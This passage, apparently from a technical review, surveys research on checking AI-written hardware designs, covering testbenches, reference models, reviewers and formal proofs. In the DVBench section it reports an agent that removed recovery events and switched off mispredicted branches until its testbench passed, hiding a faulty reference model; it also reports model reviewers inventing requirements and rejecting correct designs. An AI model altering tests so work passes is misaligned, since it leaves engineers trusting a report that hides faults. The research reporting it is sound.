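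Python has no clocks or registers, so Faver provides a template for them. Variables stored in a Python object represent registers. A `reset` function restores their initial values, and each call to a `step` function represents one rising edge of the clock. The language model writes only the calculation. Fixed rules add the correct reset signals to the tests and keep the inputs within their permitted widths. Faver then runs the RTL and the reference model together and reports any mismatch.

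The table gives the percentage of correct designs with and without these checks.

| Model and benchmark | No checks | Ordinary Python checks | Faver |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, RTLLM | 74 | 74 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1, VerilogEval | 83 | 83 | 85 |
| Kimi K2, RTLLM | 67 | 69 | 74 |
| Kimi K2, VerilogEval | 74 | 74 | 81 |

Checks written at a higher level clearly helped, although the same model wrote both the design and the checks. But the improvement does not show that errors in the design and the checks became independent. Models write Python better than RTL, so the checks may contain fewer errors. Better tests also contributed. When Mu and colleagues added only the template for reference models, the average gain was 2.75 percentage points, and most of the largest gains appeared after they added Faver's method of generating tests.

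Their own analysis shows how weak a useful check can be. Let x be the proportion of designs that are correct before checking, a the probability that a correct design passes, and b the probability that a wrong one passes. The proportion of correct designs among those that pass is

xa / (xa + (1 − x)b)

With x = 0.74, a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the result is 84 percent. Faver also retries failed designs, so the formula doesn't reproduce its results exactly. But the formula shows that a check can produce an improvement of this size even when it passes half of all wrong designs.

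Faver is also vulnerable to errors in the rewritten specification. If the rewrite omits the buffer's exception, the reference model will lack it, and a correct design will fail the check. Faver then revises only the RTL, so it may copy the reference model's mistake into the design.

*ChipMATE* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to having separate authors for the design and its check. The researchers trained one model to write Verilog and another to write Python reference models. Neither is given the other's code. A program runs both versions on 1,000 random inputs and describes any mismatch, and each model then revises its own code or leaves it unchanged. The system keeps a revision only if it makes the outputs agree more often. Without this rule, accuracy fell by 11.6 to 14.3 percentage points, because the two models passed errors back and forth.

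Both models belong to the same family, since they started from the same small version of Qwen3.5. On VerilogEval, the smaller pair solved 75.0 percent of the tasks. Its Verilog model alone solved 67.4 percent, and its Python model alone wrote correct reference models for 77.6 percent. The larger pair solved 80.1 percent, compared with 75.3 percent for its Verilog model alone and 82.4 percent for its Python model alone. The checks thus raised the designs' accuracy toward their own but not beyond it. Because the reference models were more accurate than the designs, this gain is not evidence that the two models make independent errors.

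The training of these models only partly addresses shared errors. The models earn one bonus only if both correct a mismatch properly, so agreeing on a wrong output does not earn it. A second, more heavily weighted reward grows with their agreement whether or not the output is right. Most of the reward depends on each model's own correctness, which probably limits the harm. Yu and colleagues do not report how often the finished pair agrees on a wrong design.

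Wu, Gokmen and colleagues at Stanford developed BEHAVE, which uses an even more abstract reference model, with no clock cycles unless the task requires them. When the RTL accepts an input, BEHAVE passes the same input to the reference model, and when the RTL marks an output as valid, BEHAVE compares it with the model's output. The researchers point out that a Python model that follows the circuit cycle by cycle can keep much of the circuit's control logic. For example, ChipMATE's model of a division circuit carries control variables between clock cycles, while BEHAVE's performs the division in a single call and so cannot contain an error in that logic.

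If a specification does not fix how long a result may take, this comparison leaves out timing and accepts the serial-to-parallel converter whether its valid signal rises in cycle 8 or cycle 9. That is correct if neighboring circuits wait for the signal, but it misses an error if one of them reads the byte in a fixed cycle. A project would still need a separate timing check, and whoever writes it would have to interpret the ambiguous sentence.

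### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published study in which several models each write both the RTL and the checks from the same specifications, and every design is then tested with every model's checks. Researchers have compared models as designers and as verifiers, and have let one model or family do both jobs. Nobody has therefore measured how much using a different model for the checks reduces false passes in hardware.

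An experiment could have three models each write designs and checks, giving nine combinations of designer and checker, three of which use the same model for both. It would need a hidden reference design to identify the wrong designs. Researchers would need to test whether each model's checks miss more of its own errors than their general quality predicts. Comparing the three same-model combinations with the other six would not be enough, because one model might write better checks for every design. Including checks written by human engineers would show how the result compares with the usual division of labor.

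BEHAVE already has much of the data needed to test whether using different models helps. In its evaluation, eight off-the-shelf models each wrote an RTL design and a reference model for each of 60 tasks, and the system graded the two separately against a hidden reference. GPT-5.6 Terra got 85 percent of the designs and 90 percent of the reference models right, so nine designs and six reference models were wrong. The percentages do not show how many tasks had both wrong. If the errors were independent, the number would be about one, but it could be anywhere from zero to six, and the two might still give different wrong outputs. Running each model's designs against every model's reference models would show how often both make the same error on these 60 tasks, without requiring any new designs or reference models.

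## How AI-written testbenches perform against hidden reference designs

A wrong design can pass because its check is weak, which means a high q in the formula for false passes, or because the check contains the same error, which makes r positive. More tests can strengthen a weak check but cannot expose a shared misreading.

Several recent studies grade designs or checks against a hidden reference design, a correct circuit that the AI never sees. Most of their results measure how weak the checks are, but are easy to mistake for measurements of errors that a design and its checks share.

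### The DVBench experiment

*DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 95 complete verification tasks, ranging from basic logic to large parts of processors. The designs came from public code repositories and ranged from 142 to 22,722 lines of RTL. Nineteen experts spent three months preparing the tasks and kept only those for which an expert's testbench scored above 90 percent on every coverage measure.

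Each agent received a specification, a list of the design's ports and parameters, and access to a simulator. It had to produce a list of features to verify, a test plan, a reference model and a full testbench in UVM (Universal Verification Methodology), a standard framework for testbenches. An agent succeeded at a task only if its work met five requirements:

- The testbench compiles.
- It reports no errors on the correct design in three runs with different random inputs.
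- It reports an error on each of ten mutants.
- Its tests reach at least 90 percent on each of four coverage measures (lines, conditions, branches and signal changes).
- The reference model predicts every output correctly when the researchers run it separately on their own input sequences, a step known as strict replay.

The agents never saw the RTL, but while working, each could run its testbench on the correct design up to 50 times and inspect the error messages and the signals at the ports. A new chip project has no correct design to test against, so its agents could end up adjusting their checks to match a faulty one.

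The table shows the best result for each of the five models, as a number of tasks out of 95.

| Agent system and model | Accepts the correct design | Exact reference model | Catches all ten mutants | Meets all coverage targets | Meets every requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 90 | 67 | 53 | 35 | 20 |
| Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol | 90 | 67 | 50 | 34 | 19 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 89 | 68 | 41 | 34 | 16 |
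| Claude Code, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92 | 56 | 44 | 28 | 14 |
| OpenCode, GLM 5.3 | 12 | 15 | 8 | 10 | 5 |

Codex with GPT-6 Astra did best, with an overall success rate of 21.05 percent. Its testbenches still caught 86 percent of the mutants on average, and more tasks failed for insufficient coverage than for missing any other requirement. The agent spent only about 16 minutes on each task. Qian and colleagues give no score for human engineers working under the same rules, so the success rate doesn't show whether people would do better.

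The failures overlapped far more than chance would predict. All 13 tested combinations of agent system and model failed the same 69 tasks. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, they would all have failed only about 14. This is the uneven difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described, although two agents that fail the same task may have made different mistakes.

### Reference models that were right only on their own tests

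Codex and GPT-6 Astra wrote 90 testbenches that accepted the correct design, and these provide the result most relevant to independence. In 26 of them, the reference model made at least one wrong prediction during the strict replay. The agent's own tests had compared each of these 26 models with a correct circuit and found no difference.

A wrong reference model can pass such a comparison only if the tests omit the inputs it handles wrongly. Qian and colleagues point out that an agent develops its stimulus and its reference model together, so one simplification can affect both. If the agent overlooks a situation, the reference model handles it wrongly and the tests never create it. Other language models also produced faulty reference models, in at least 36 of the 92 testbenches that accepted the correct design for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and at least 21 of 89 for Claude Opus 5.5.

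One task shows how a testbench's choice of inputs can hide an error. In it, a sender writes data to a circuit, and the transfer happens in the clock cycle when the sender signals that its data are valid and the circuit signals that it is ready. After this handshake, the sender may put different data on the wires, but the agent's testbench always held the address and data steady until the circuit confirmed the write. A faulty circuit that read the wires after the handshake instead of during it therefore behaved exactly like a correct one.

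Suppose the handshake takes place in cycle 3 with the value A5 on the wires, and the faulty circuit reads them in cycle 5. If A5 is still there, the circuit stores the right value. If the sender switches to 3C in cycle 4, the circuit stores 3C. A reference model could contain the same mistake, which gives four combinations:

| Design reads the data | Reference model reads the data | Verdict if the data stay the same | Verdict if the data change after the handshake |
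|---|---|---|---|
| At the handshake | At the handshake | Pass | Pass |
| Too late | At the handshake | Pass | Fail |
| At the handshake | Too late | Pass | Fail |
| Too late | Too late | Pass | Pass |

DVBench's mutants, such as the one that survived in this task, test the case where the design is faulty and the model is correct. The strict replay checks for a faulty model by comparing it with a correct design. Neither tests the case in the last row, where the design and the model make the same mistake, so better stimulus doesn't help.

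The 26 faulty models are therefore evidence that a check's stimulus and reference model can share errors. They do not measure how often an AI-written design and its check share an error, because the agents did not write the designs. If the same agent had also written the RTL, it could have made the same simplification there. Replaying outside inputs would then have revealed the mistake only if someone had a correct design to compare with.

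Some of the 26 models may have read the specification correctly, since a single wrong prediction was enough to fail and some of the errors may concern details that rarely matter. Qian and colleagues examined 50 failed attempts by the same agent from an earlier round and attributed 13 mainly to the reference model. Seven of these involved startup values or signals that were undefined or undriven, and six involved the circuit's function or timing.

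### Changing the tests until they pass

When a design and its check disagree, an agent can also make the test pass by changing its inputs. Claude Code with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did this while verifying a fetch target queue, a processor component that stores predicted instruction addresses. The agent's reference model mishandled recovery from wrong predictions, and the testbench kept reporting mismatches.

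After many attempts to correct the model, the agent removed the recovery events from one long stretch of the test, and the testbench accepted the correct design. When the agent later replaced the random inputs, 13 errors appeared. It eventually restored an earlier version and switched off mispredicted branches in the period after a reset, and the testbench passed again. In the strict replay, the model was wrong at 1,888 of 24,561 points. Six other combinations of agent system and AI model completed the same task.

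The record shows no sign that the agent meant to hide the fault. But an engineer who read only the final report would have seen a testbench with no errors. In a real project, the mismatches could equally have come from a bug in the design, and removing the same events would have hidden that bug.

### What mutation testing can show

A testbench's mutation score is the proportion of mutants for which it reports an error. The testbench must also accept the original design, because one that reported an error on every circuit would score 100 percent.

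Some changes to a circuit don't affect its outputs, so no test could detect them. Qian and colleagues therefore kept only mutants that compiled and whose outputs differed from the correct design's under legal inputs. They based each mutant on a requirement and a plausible implementation mistake. For example, one FIFO mutant drops a value that repeats the previous one, so a testbench has to send the same value twice in a row to detect the bug.

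A testbench can be weak even when its reference model is correct. For a FIFO buffer with eight 32-bit entries, Codex and GPT-6 Astra wrote a testbench with an exact reference model. It met all the coverage targets and made more than 16,000 comparisons, but caught only four of the ten mutants. One of the mutants it missed let data pass into storage throughout the high half of each clock cycle instead of capturing it at the rising edge. The testbench changed its data only during the low half, so the mutant's outputs matched those of the correct design.

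In another task, by contrast, the agent's reference model used the wrong default for a memory's write mask, the setting that selects which bits to overwrite. The testbench still killed all ten mutants, none of which depended on that setting.

Even a perfect score does not show that a check contains the right requirement. DVBench creates its mutants from a correct design, so every mutant departs from correct behavior. A project has to create them from its own design, which may be wrong. If the customer for the serial-to-parallel converter described earlier needs the valid signal in cycle 9, but both the design and the testbench use cycle 8, then a mutant that delays the signal by one cycle does what the customer needs. The testbench would reject that mutant and score a point for it.

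The scores may also overstate how well checks catch real mistakes. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave twelve models two versions of each of 42 designs, one with a real AI-written bug and one with an automatically inserted bug. Across 504 reviews of each type, the models missed the real bug 28 times and the inserted bug 9 times. Mahmud suggests this is because an inserted bug changes a single visible symbol, while an AI-written bug sits in code that a model generated to look right. This explanation applies to models that read the code. The difference may be smaller for testbenches, which check only the design's outputs.

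### Reviewers that reject correct designs

Mahmud found that models were mainly too strict when they reviewed RTL by reading it, although the evidence so far might suggest that AI checkers are mainly too lenient. The main experiment used 114 pairs of Verilog modules. Each pair had one correct and one buggy module for the same specification. Of the buggy modules, 97 were real failed attempts by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models and 17 contained faults that engineers had inserted by hand. Simulation confirmed which module in each pair was correct.

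In each review, a model saw the specification and one module, and had to label the module correct or buggy, or abstain. It had no simulator and could not compare the module with the other one. The twelve reviewers came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta. The table gives the results for eight of them and for all twelve combined.

| Reviewer | Buggy modules accepted | Correct modules rejected |
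|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% |
| o4-mini | 2.6% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |
| All twelve | 4.3% | 23.8% |

Altogether, the reviewers missed bugs 59 times and rejected correct modules 325 times. In the false alarms, they misapplied Verilog rules, objected to legal constructs, and invented requirements about delays or resets that were not in the specification. If one module in ten is faulty, nearly three quarters of the modules that GPT-5.4 rejects will be correct, compared with about one in seven for Claude Haiku 5.5.

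The overall ratio combines models that performed very differently. Five of the weaker reviewers produced 252 of the 325 false rejections, and Llama 3.3 alone missed 30 of the 59 bugs. Claude Haiku 5.5, the best reviewer, missed four bugs and rejected two correct modules, so it showed no tendency to be too strict.

Some reviewers also had low miss rates because they rejected almost everything. When Mahmud asked GPT-4.1 to trace the circuit's behavior before giving its verdict, its overall accuracy improved. Its false rejections fell from 58.8 to 19.3 percent, but its missed bugs rose from 1.8 to 8.8 percent. In an audit of the reviewers' explanations, 94 percent of those given for correct "buggy" verdicts identified the real defect. Llama 3.3 called 74 percent of the buggy modules buggy, but its explanation was right for only 41 percent of them.

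The experiment could not test whether models are more lenient toward RTL from their own family, because none of the reviewers was a Qwen model. The only family effect appeared in the audit, where GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the explanations. Both favored explanations from their own families, Sonnet by as much as 9 percentage points. They were grading prose about a circuit already known to be faulty, so this result is at most a reason to test for a similar bias toward RTL.

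Mahmud asked three of the reviewers for five answers on each module, with some randomness, and used the majority verdict. Accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, and all five answers agreed on 93 to 94 percent of the modules. The reviewers' errors were therefore mostly consistent, and asking the same model again is unlikely to correct them.

These results are good evidence that language models are not lenient by nature, but much weaker evidence that a designer and a reviewer will not misread a specification in the same way. The buggy modules came from older models that make mistakes stronger reviewers would not, and Mahmud removed tasks whose specifications were incomplete or contradicted the reference design. Those are the cases where a designer and a reviewer are most likely to fill a gap in the same way. The modules were also short, at 6 to 134 lines.

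DVBench shows the reverse pattern. The best agent's testbenches rejected only five of 95 correct designs, but 42 of the testbenches let at least one mutant through. The agents could run their testbenches on the correct design and remove false alarms before submitting, while Mahmud's reviewers gave a verdict without running anything. Whether an AI checker is too strict or too lenient thus depends heavily on what it can adjust its verdict to match, which in a project is usually the design under test.

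### Where the figure of 44.2 percent comes from

*Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (Li, Mandell and Pan, 2026) reports that 44.2 percent of AI-written designs that pass the RTLLM benchmark's testbenches fail formal verification. This figure comes from one benchmark and may not hold for all AI-written designs that pass their tests.

In *RealBench*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked designs that a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, wrote for the 50 tasks in RTLLM's second version. RTLLM's testbenches passed 51.3 percent of the designs, but equivalence checking proved only 28.6 percent of all designs equivalent to RTLLM's reference designs. The difference of 22.7 percentage points is 44.2 percent of the designs that passed.

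The testbenches came from the benchmark rather than from GPT-4-Turbo, so the figure measures how weak those checks were. It may also overstate the number of real bugs, because equivalence checking requires a design to produce the same outputs as one reference design. A design can differ from the reference and still meet the specification if the specification leaves something open, such as an output's value before the first reset.

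The proportion of passing designs that fail an equivalence check also depends on the model that wrote them. Jin and colleagues tested several models on 60 larger modules, using testbenches that executed every line of the reference designs. About 53 percent of GPT-4-Turbo's passing designs failed the equivalence check, but none of those by OpenAI's o1-preview did. A better model writes fewer wrong designs for a weak testbench to miss, so GPT-4-Turbo's figure is a poor guide to current models.

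*NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025) reports an even wider gap. The researchers removed one module at a time from designs that hobbyists, students and engineers had submitted for manufacture through the Tiny Tapeout program, and asked models to write the missing module. When the new code compiled, it passed the project's own tests 95 to 97 percent of the time. But the best model produced a module equivalent to the original in only 23.4 percent of the 1,114 tasks.

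Many of those tests checked very little. The median project's tests covered about 67 percent of the design and contained a single assertion. The models also received no specification and had to infer the missing module's behavior from the surrounding code, which makes many of the equivalence failures unsurprising. The wrong modules passed because the tests were weak, and there is no need to assume that whoever wrote the tests shared the models' mistakes.

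### Designs that copy a testbench's error

Li and colleagues also measured errors that a design and its check shared. They examined three benchmarks and found nine problems in which the description requires one behavior but the official testbench checks for another, so a design can pass only by departing from its description.

MAGE is a system of several agents that writes and debugs RTL. When the official testbench was hidden, it passed none of the nine problems with Gemini 3.8 Flash and one with Gemini 4 Argon. When it could use the testbench's results to revise its designs, it passed six with Flash and eight with Argon.

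The contradictory testbenches existed before MAGE started, and access to their results made the same errors much more likely in the designs. This is a direct loss of verification independence, but the errors passed from the testbenches to the designs, the reverse of the copying described earlier. Hiding the RTL from the testbench writer would not prevent this, because the designer would still see the testbench results.

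## What formal proof can and cannot make independent

A formal tool does not interpret the specification, so it cannot misread it the way a model can. But it will prove an assertion that contains the same misreading as the RTL, as happened with the FIFO buffer and the converter.

A watchdog timer is small enough to show this in full. Software on a chip must regularly send a signal, `kick`, to show that it has not stalled, and the timer restarts the chip if the signal stops. Suppose the specification reads: "`alarm` goes high in the cycle after `kick` has been low for more than four cycles in a row." A model takes "more than four" to mean "at least four" and writes this RTL:

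```systemverilog
always_ff @(posedge clk)
  if (rst || kick) n <= 0;
  else if (n < 4)  n <= n + 1;

assign alarm = (n == 4);
```

With the same reading, it writes a three-line assertion, in which `[*4]` means "for four cycles in a row":

```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
  (!kick)[*4]
  |=> alarm);
```

### How a tool proves the assertion

To check the assertion, the tool adds a monitor to the circuit, in this case a second counter, m, that counts cycles with `kick` low, up to four. The combined state (n, m) starts at (0, 0) after a reset. A cycle with `kick` high returns it to (0, 0), and a cycle with `kick` low raises both numbers by one until they reach four. The circuit can therefore reach only five pairs, from (0, 0) to (4, 4). The assertion requires `alarm` to be high whenever m is 4, and in the only reachable pair where m is 4, n is also 4, so `alarm`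 is high. This proves the assertion for every sequence of inputs.

Most designs have far too many states to list, so tools turn the question into a logical formula. Let I(s) mean that s is a state right after reset, T(s, s′) that the design can move from s to s′ in one cycle, and P(s) that the assertion holds in s. The tool then asks a program called a solver to satisfy

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ)

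Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver finds none for any k up to some limit, the assertion holds for that many cycles but may fail later. With a limit of three cycles, the tool would find no counterexample to the opposite assertion, which ends in `!alarm`, because the alarm cannot sound that early.

The tool can remove the limit by induction, showing that P holds after reset and that no single cycle leads from a state where P holds to one where it fails. For the watchdog, the second step fails at first because the pair (0, 3) satisfies P, but one more low cycle leads to (1, 4), where the alarm should be high and isn't. The circuit can never reach (0, 3), but the tool needs an additional fact, here n = m, to exclude it. Such facts can be hard to find in a large design, and a tool that runs out of time reports the assertion as undetermined.

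An undetermined result is not a pass, and whether a tool reaches a definite result can depend on the solver. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis, 2026) compared four solvers on bounded proofs of 15 to 500 cycles. Z3 timed out on three designs that the other three solvers completed.

### Proving that two circuits are equal

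Equivalence checking replaces the assertion with a second circuit. The tool connects both circuits to the same inputs and uses a solver to search for a case in which their outputs differ. *VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee and colleagues, 2026) points out that this takes more computation than simulation and requires a trusted reference design.

*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that shows the method at its most independent. The system's agents rewrite a circuit of logic gates as readable RTL, one piece at a time, and a formal checker compares each rewrite with the original gates. Normally the checker treats the values stored in registers as free inputs, which keeps each proof small but can make it reject a correct rewrite. Suppose exactly one of four register bits is high at any time. A rewrite that relies on this fact may behave differently from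 the original gates when two bits are high, although that never happens. In such cases the checker uses a slower, sequential proof that considers only reachable states. If a proof fails, the agent gets the counterexample and up to two more attempts. If those also fail, the system keeps the original gates.

No model wrote those gates, so a model's misreading cannot affect the reference. The proof shows only that the RTL behaves the same way as the gates, including any errors in them.

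### Proofs that test nothing

A formal verification tool will prove any assertion whose precondition never occurs, for example because it depends on an invented signal. Engineers call such a proof vacuous, and they had this problem long before AI wrote assertions. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes an IBM team as finding that typically 20 percent of specifications pass vacuously in the first formal runs on a new design. The team found that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment.

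Vacuous assertions also distort coverage. Mali and Karfa found that 72 of one system's 245 assertions for an I2C bus controller were vacuous, yet the tool reported 86 percent formal coverage.

A misreading can also enter through an assumption. Formal tools need assumptions about which inputs are legal, or they report failures that could never occur in use. Suppose a model misreads the fourth sentence of the FIFO buffer's specification as forbidding writes to a full buffer, and adds the assumption that `write` is never high while `full` is high. The correct assertion, `full && read && write |=> full`, is then vacuous because its condition can never occur, so the tool will prove it even for the circuit that drops the byte.

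The usual safeguard is a cover property, which has the tool search for a way to make the precondition occur. In *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL*, about one in ten of the usable model-written assertions for two groups of designs never triggered in any proof or simulation. Krishnamurthy and colleagues go further by testing assertions against mutants, which are copies of the design with inserted faults. When a mutant satisfies every assertion, they give it to a model, which strengthens the assertions. On six of seven designs, the final assertions caught at least 90 percent of the valid mutants. On the seventh, a memory controller, they caught only 37 percent, because many of the inserted timing faults had no visible effect within the 500 cycles the proof explored.

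### Proven, meaningful and wrong

The watchdog's assertion passes both of these checks, because its precondition is easy to reach and the assertion fails on a mutant that never raises the alarm. But it also fails on a mutant that changes both 4s in the RTL to 5, even though that mutant is the correct circuit.

An assertion based on the correct reading exposes the error immediately:

```systemverilog
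assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
  kick ##1 (!kick)[*4]
  |=> !alarm);
```

This one requires the alarm to stay low after a kick followed by exactly four cycles without one (`##1` means "one cycle later"). The tool returns a counterexample in which `alarm` is high after that sequence. On the finished chip, software that kicked the watchdog every fifth cycle, as the specification allows, would trigger a restart each time.

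In *SpecAlign*, Imperial and Zheng (2026) tried to count proven assertions that misstate the specification. GPT-5 compared 281 model-written assertions with the specifications, and a formal tool then checked the assertions against a trusted design. The tool proved 152 assertions, including 46 that GPT-5 had labeled as contradicting the specification.

That 30 percent is not a rate of shared misreadings. If the design is correct, a meaningful assertion that holds for it cannot forbid correct behavior. The label also covered assertions that were vacuous, too narrow or too broad. Imperial and Zheng give the example of an assertion that a clock has a known value when it rises, which is true of any working clock. The labels also contain errors. GPT-5 judged 78 assertions to be supported by the specification, but 23 of them failed on the trusted design.

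Imperial and Zheng then used GPT-5's feedback to revise assertions from another system. The number of assertions labeled contradictory fell from 142 to 6 for one design and from 148 to 0 for another. But GPT-5 also evaluated the revised assertions, so any misreading of its own would have remained.

Assertions can also be correct but check too little of the design. Mali and Karfa had a model write vaguer versions of the specification for their four-bit adder, then write assertions from them. The tool proved all eight assertions from the vaguest version, but they covered only 7.5 percent of the design. In VERI-SURE, Liu, Zhou and Jiang describe a faulty serial-bus circuit that gave wrong outputs in simulation without failing any of the generated assertions, because the assertions omitted the relevant timing condition.

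This example imitates the setup tested in *Bridging the Semantic Gap*, where one model writes both the assertions and the RTL. The model first writes assertions from the specification, then translates them into plain-language requirements and adds these to the prompt for the RTL. A formal tool checks each design, and the model attributes each failure to the RTL, the specification or the assertion.

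On five hard tasks from the RTLLM benchmark, the ten designs for each task initially showed four to nine different behaviors. After one round of repair, all ten agreed on every task and passed the official tests. Results were weaker on larger designs. With GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, the share of correct designs rose from 12 to 43 percent on parts of a floating-point unit and from 32 to 63 percent on parts of a processor. The rest were wrong despite the assertions, but the paper does not report how many of them satisfied every assertion, so the rate of false passes is unknown.

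### Proving RTL against a C program

If a trusted program already defines the right answers, a tool can compare the RTL with that instead of with model-written assertions. Chipmakers often have such a program in C or C++, especially for arithmetic. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRTL*, built a system that uses one both to plan the RTL and to check it:

1. A compiler divides the C program into functions and works out which ones depend on others.
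2. Starting with the functions that depend on nothing else, a model writes an RTL block for each one.
3. The model also writes a harness, a short file that gives the block and its C function the same inputs and requires the same outputs.
4. A tool called hw-cbmc either proves that they match or returns a counterexample, which a model uses to repair the RTL. The system allows 20 rounds of repair.

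The researchers ran the system 20 times on arithmetic for two number formats, using GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The first attempt succeeded in 5 to 95 percent of runs, depending on the block. After repairs, every run succeeded for 15 of the 23 blocks and complete operations listed in their table. The lowest final rates, 70 and 80 percent, were for two operations spread over several clock cycles. A half-precision adder had more than 1,100 lines of RTL, including its parts. When a model had to write that adder as one piece, with the same tool checking it, no run succeeded.

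Counterexamples raised the success rate on one difficult block from 55 to 95 percent. The proofs do not cover efficiency, and the two generated multipliers that the researchers compared with engineers' versions were larger and slower.

How independent these proofs are depends on who wrote the C reference. The reference for the half-precision operations came from Berkeley SoftFloat, an existing library, and the researchers wrote the one for the other format, HiFloat8, by hand. GPT-5's misreading of the arithmetic could not have entered either reference, so the proofs are strong evidence that the RTL computes the right values.

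These proofs are weaker evidence about timing. An ordinary C function has no clock, so the harness must specify how many cycles the circuit needs to produce its result. In FormalRTL, the agent that writes the RTL gets this number from the prose specification and also writes it into the harness. If the agent misreads "after three cycles" as two, the RTL and the harness can both use two, and the tool will prove that the values match in the wrong cycle. An engineer could prevent this by setting the number in advance.

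Many new blocks have no existing C program to serve as a reference, so a model may write the reference as well as the RTL, as in Faver, described earlier, and *AutoVeriFix* (2025). RTL proved equivalent to such a reference would share all of its misreadings of the specification.

*RefEvo* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses this risk, which it calls "Coupled Validation Failure". One agent writes a reference model in SystemC, a hardware-modeling extension of C++, and another writes its testbench. When the two disagree, an arbiter agent consults the specification and decides which to correct. On a benchmark of 20 designs, 95 percent of the reference models written with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 matched trusted RTL in simulation. When the language models planned the work but did not revise it, the rate ranged from 15 to 35 percent across all five tested.

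But the reported gain from letting the arbiter correct testbenches came from testbenches that had wrongly rejected good models. When a model and its testbench share a misreading, there is no disagreement for the arbiter to resolve. The arbiter could still detect the error by comparing the simulation with the specification, but Zhang, Ye and colleagues do not measure how often it does.

### Proving each design step

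Li, Mandell and Pan, whose audit of benchmarks turned up the contradictory testbenches described earlier, apply proof while the design is still taking shape. They argue that testbenches give too little assurance, citing the 44.2 percent figure discussed above. Their method starts with a contract, a formal statement of what the circuit must do, and turns it into RTL through a series of small steps:

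prose → contract ⊑ version 1 ⊑ version 2 ⊑ … ⊑ finished program

The symbol ⊑ means that the version on its right permits only behavior the version on its left also permits. At each step, a model proposes a design decision, such as a case distinction or the next value of a register. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, checks that the decision preserves the contract, and software applies the decision only if it passes. Fixed rules translate the finished program into RTL.

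The example computes the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers in registers a and b. The contract requires the GCD of a and b to stay the same and does not mention an algorithm. The model proposes three cases: subtract b from a if a is larger, subtract a from b if b is larger, and otherwise do nothing. Dafny proves that the cases cover every possibility and that each subtraction preserves the GCD. Starting from 12 and 8, the registers hold 4 and 8 after one cycle and 4 and 4 after two.

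These checks reject any wrong proposal, but no proof covers the first step, in which a model translates the prose into the contract. Every later step assumes that this translation is correct. To guard against errors in it, Li, Mandell and Pan use Dafny to check that the clauses are consistent and that every output has some requirement. A model then translates the contract back into prose, and a model acting as judge compares the result with the original. An engineer may also review the contract, and the researchers list their reliance on this review as the method's first limitation.

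A case from mathematics shows why the back-translation is not enough by itself. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals whose back-translation a judge considered faithful. The statement's assumptions contradicted each other, so any conclusion would have followed from them. Dafny's consistency check targets this kind of error in a contract, but it would not flag a watchdog contract with the wording "at least four", because that contract is consistent.

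On 210 benchmark problems without defects, the designs with proofs passed hidden testbenches about as often as designs the same models wrote in a single attempt. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, 202 designs with proofs passed, compared with 198 single-attempt designs. With Gemini 4 Argon, the totals were 201 and 200. These problems leave little room for improvement, and Li, Mandell and Pan suspect that the models had memorized some of the solutions.

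On the nine defective problems, where the testbench contradicted the description, none of the proven designs passed. After the researchers rewrote the descriptions to match the testbenches, designs for six of the nine passed with each model. Both the earlier and later designs satisfied their contracts, even though the two contracts for each problem required different behavior.

The method did expose ambiguity when the researchers told the model to list everything the contract left open and to write five deliberately different designs. On each of the eight ambiguous problems, at least two of the five designs behaved differently from each other. An engineer could then choose between them, but would not have seen that there was a choice if given only a single proven design.

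### Turning RTL back into a specification

A round trip can also test a translation between prose and RTL. *SpecLoop* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with RTL that lacks good documentation. A model writes a specification from it, and the same model, shown only that specification, writes new RTL. An equivalence checker compares the new RTL with the original. If they differ, the model gets a counterexample and revises the specification.

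One test started with a counter from 0 to 999 with a synchronous reset, which takes effect only at a clock tick. The model's first specification described the reset as asynchronous, meaning it takes effect immediately, so the rebuilt counter dropped to 0 while the original still showed 10. The model used the mismatch to correct the specification, and the next round trip succeeded.

If the first specification had said only that "`reset` sets the counter to zero", a model that normally writes synchronous resets would have rebuilt the original exactly, and the checker would have proved the two circuits equal. An engineer who normally writes asynchronous resets would have built a different circuit from the same sentence. A successful round trip shows that the model can recover the RTL from its own text, but not that the text is clear to anyone else. In the extreme case, a model could swap "high"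 and "low" throughout the specification and swap them back when reading it, and every proof would succeed.

Chang and colleagues deliberately used one model for both roles so that a stronger reader would not inflate the results. To grade the specifications, they had a different reader, GPT-5 Codex, write RTL from them and ran the benchmark's tests on that RTL. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the writer, the share of VerilogEval specifications that passed rose from 86.5 percent without the loop to 94.0 percent with it. Specifications that had survived the round trip passed more often than the others, but some still failed, and GPT-5 Codex may have caused some of those failures itself. Even so, anyone using the method as a check would obviously do better with a reader from another model family.

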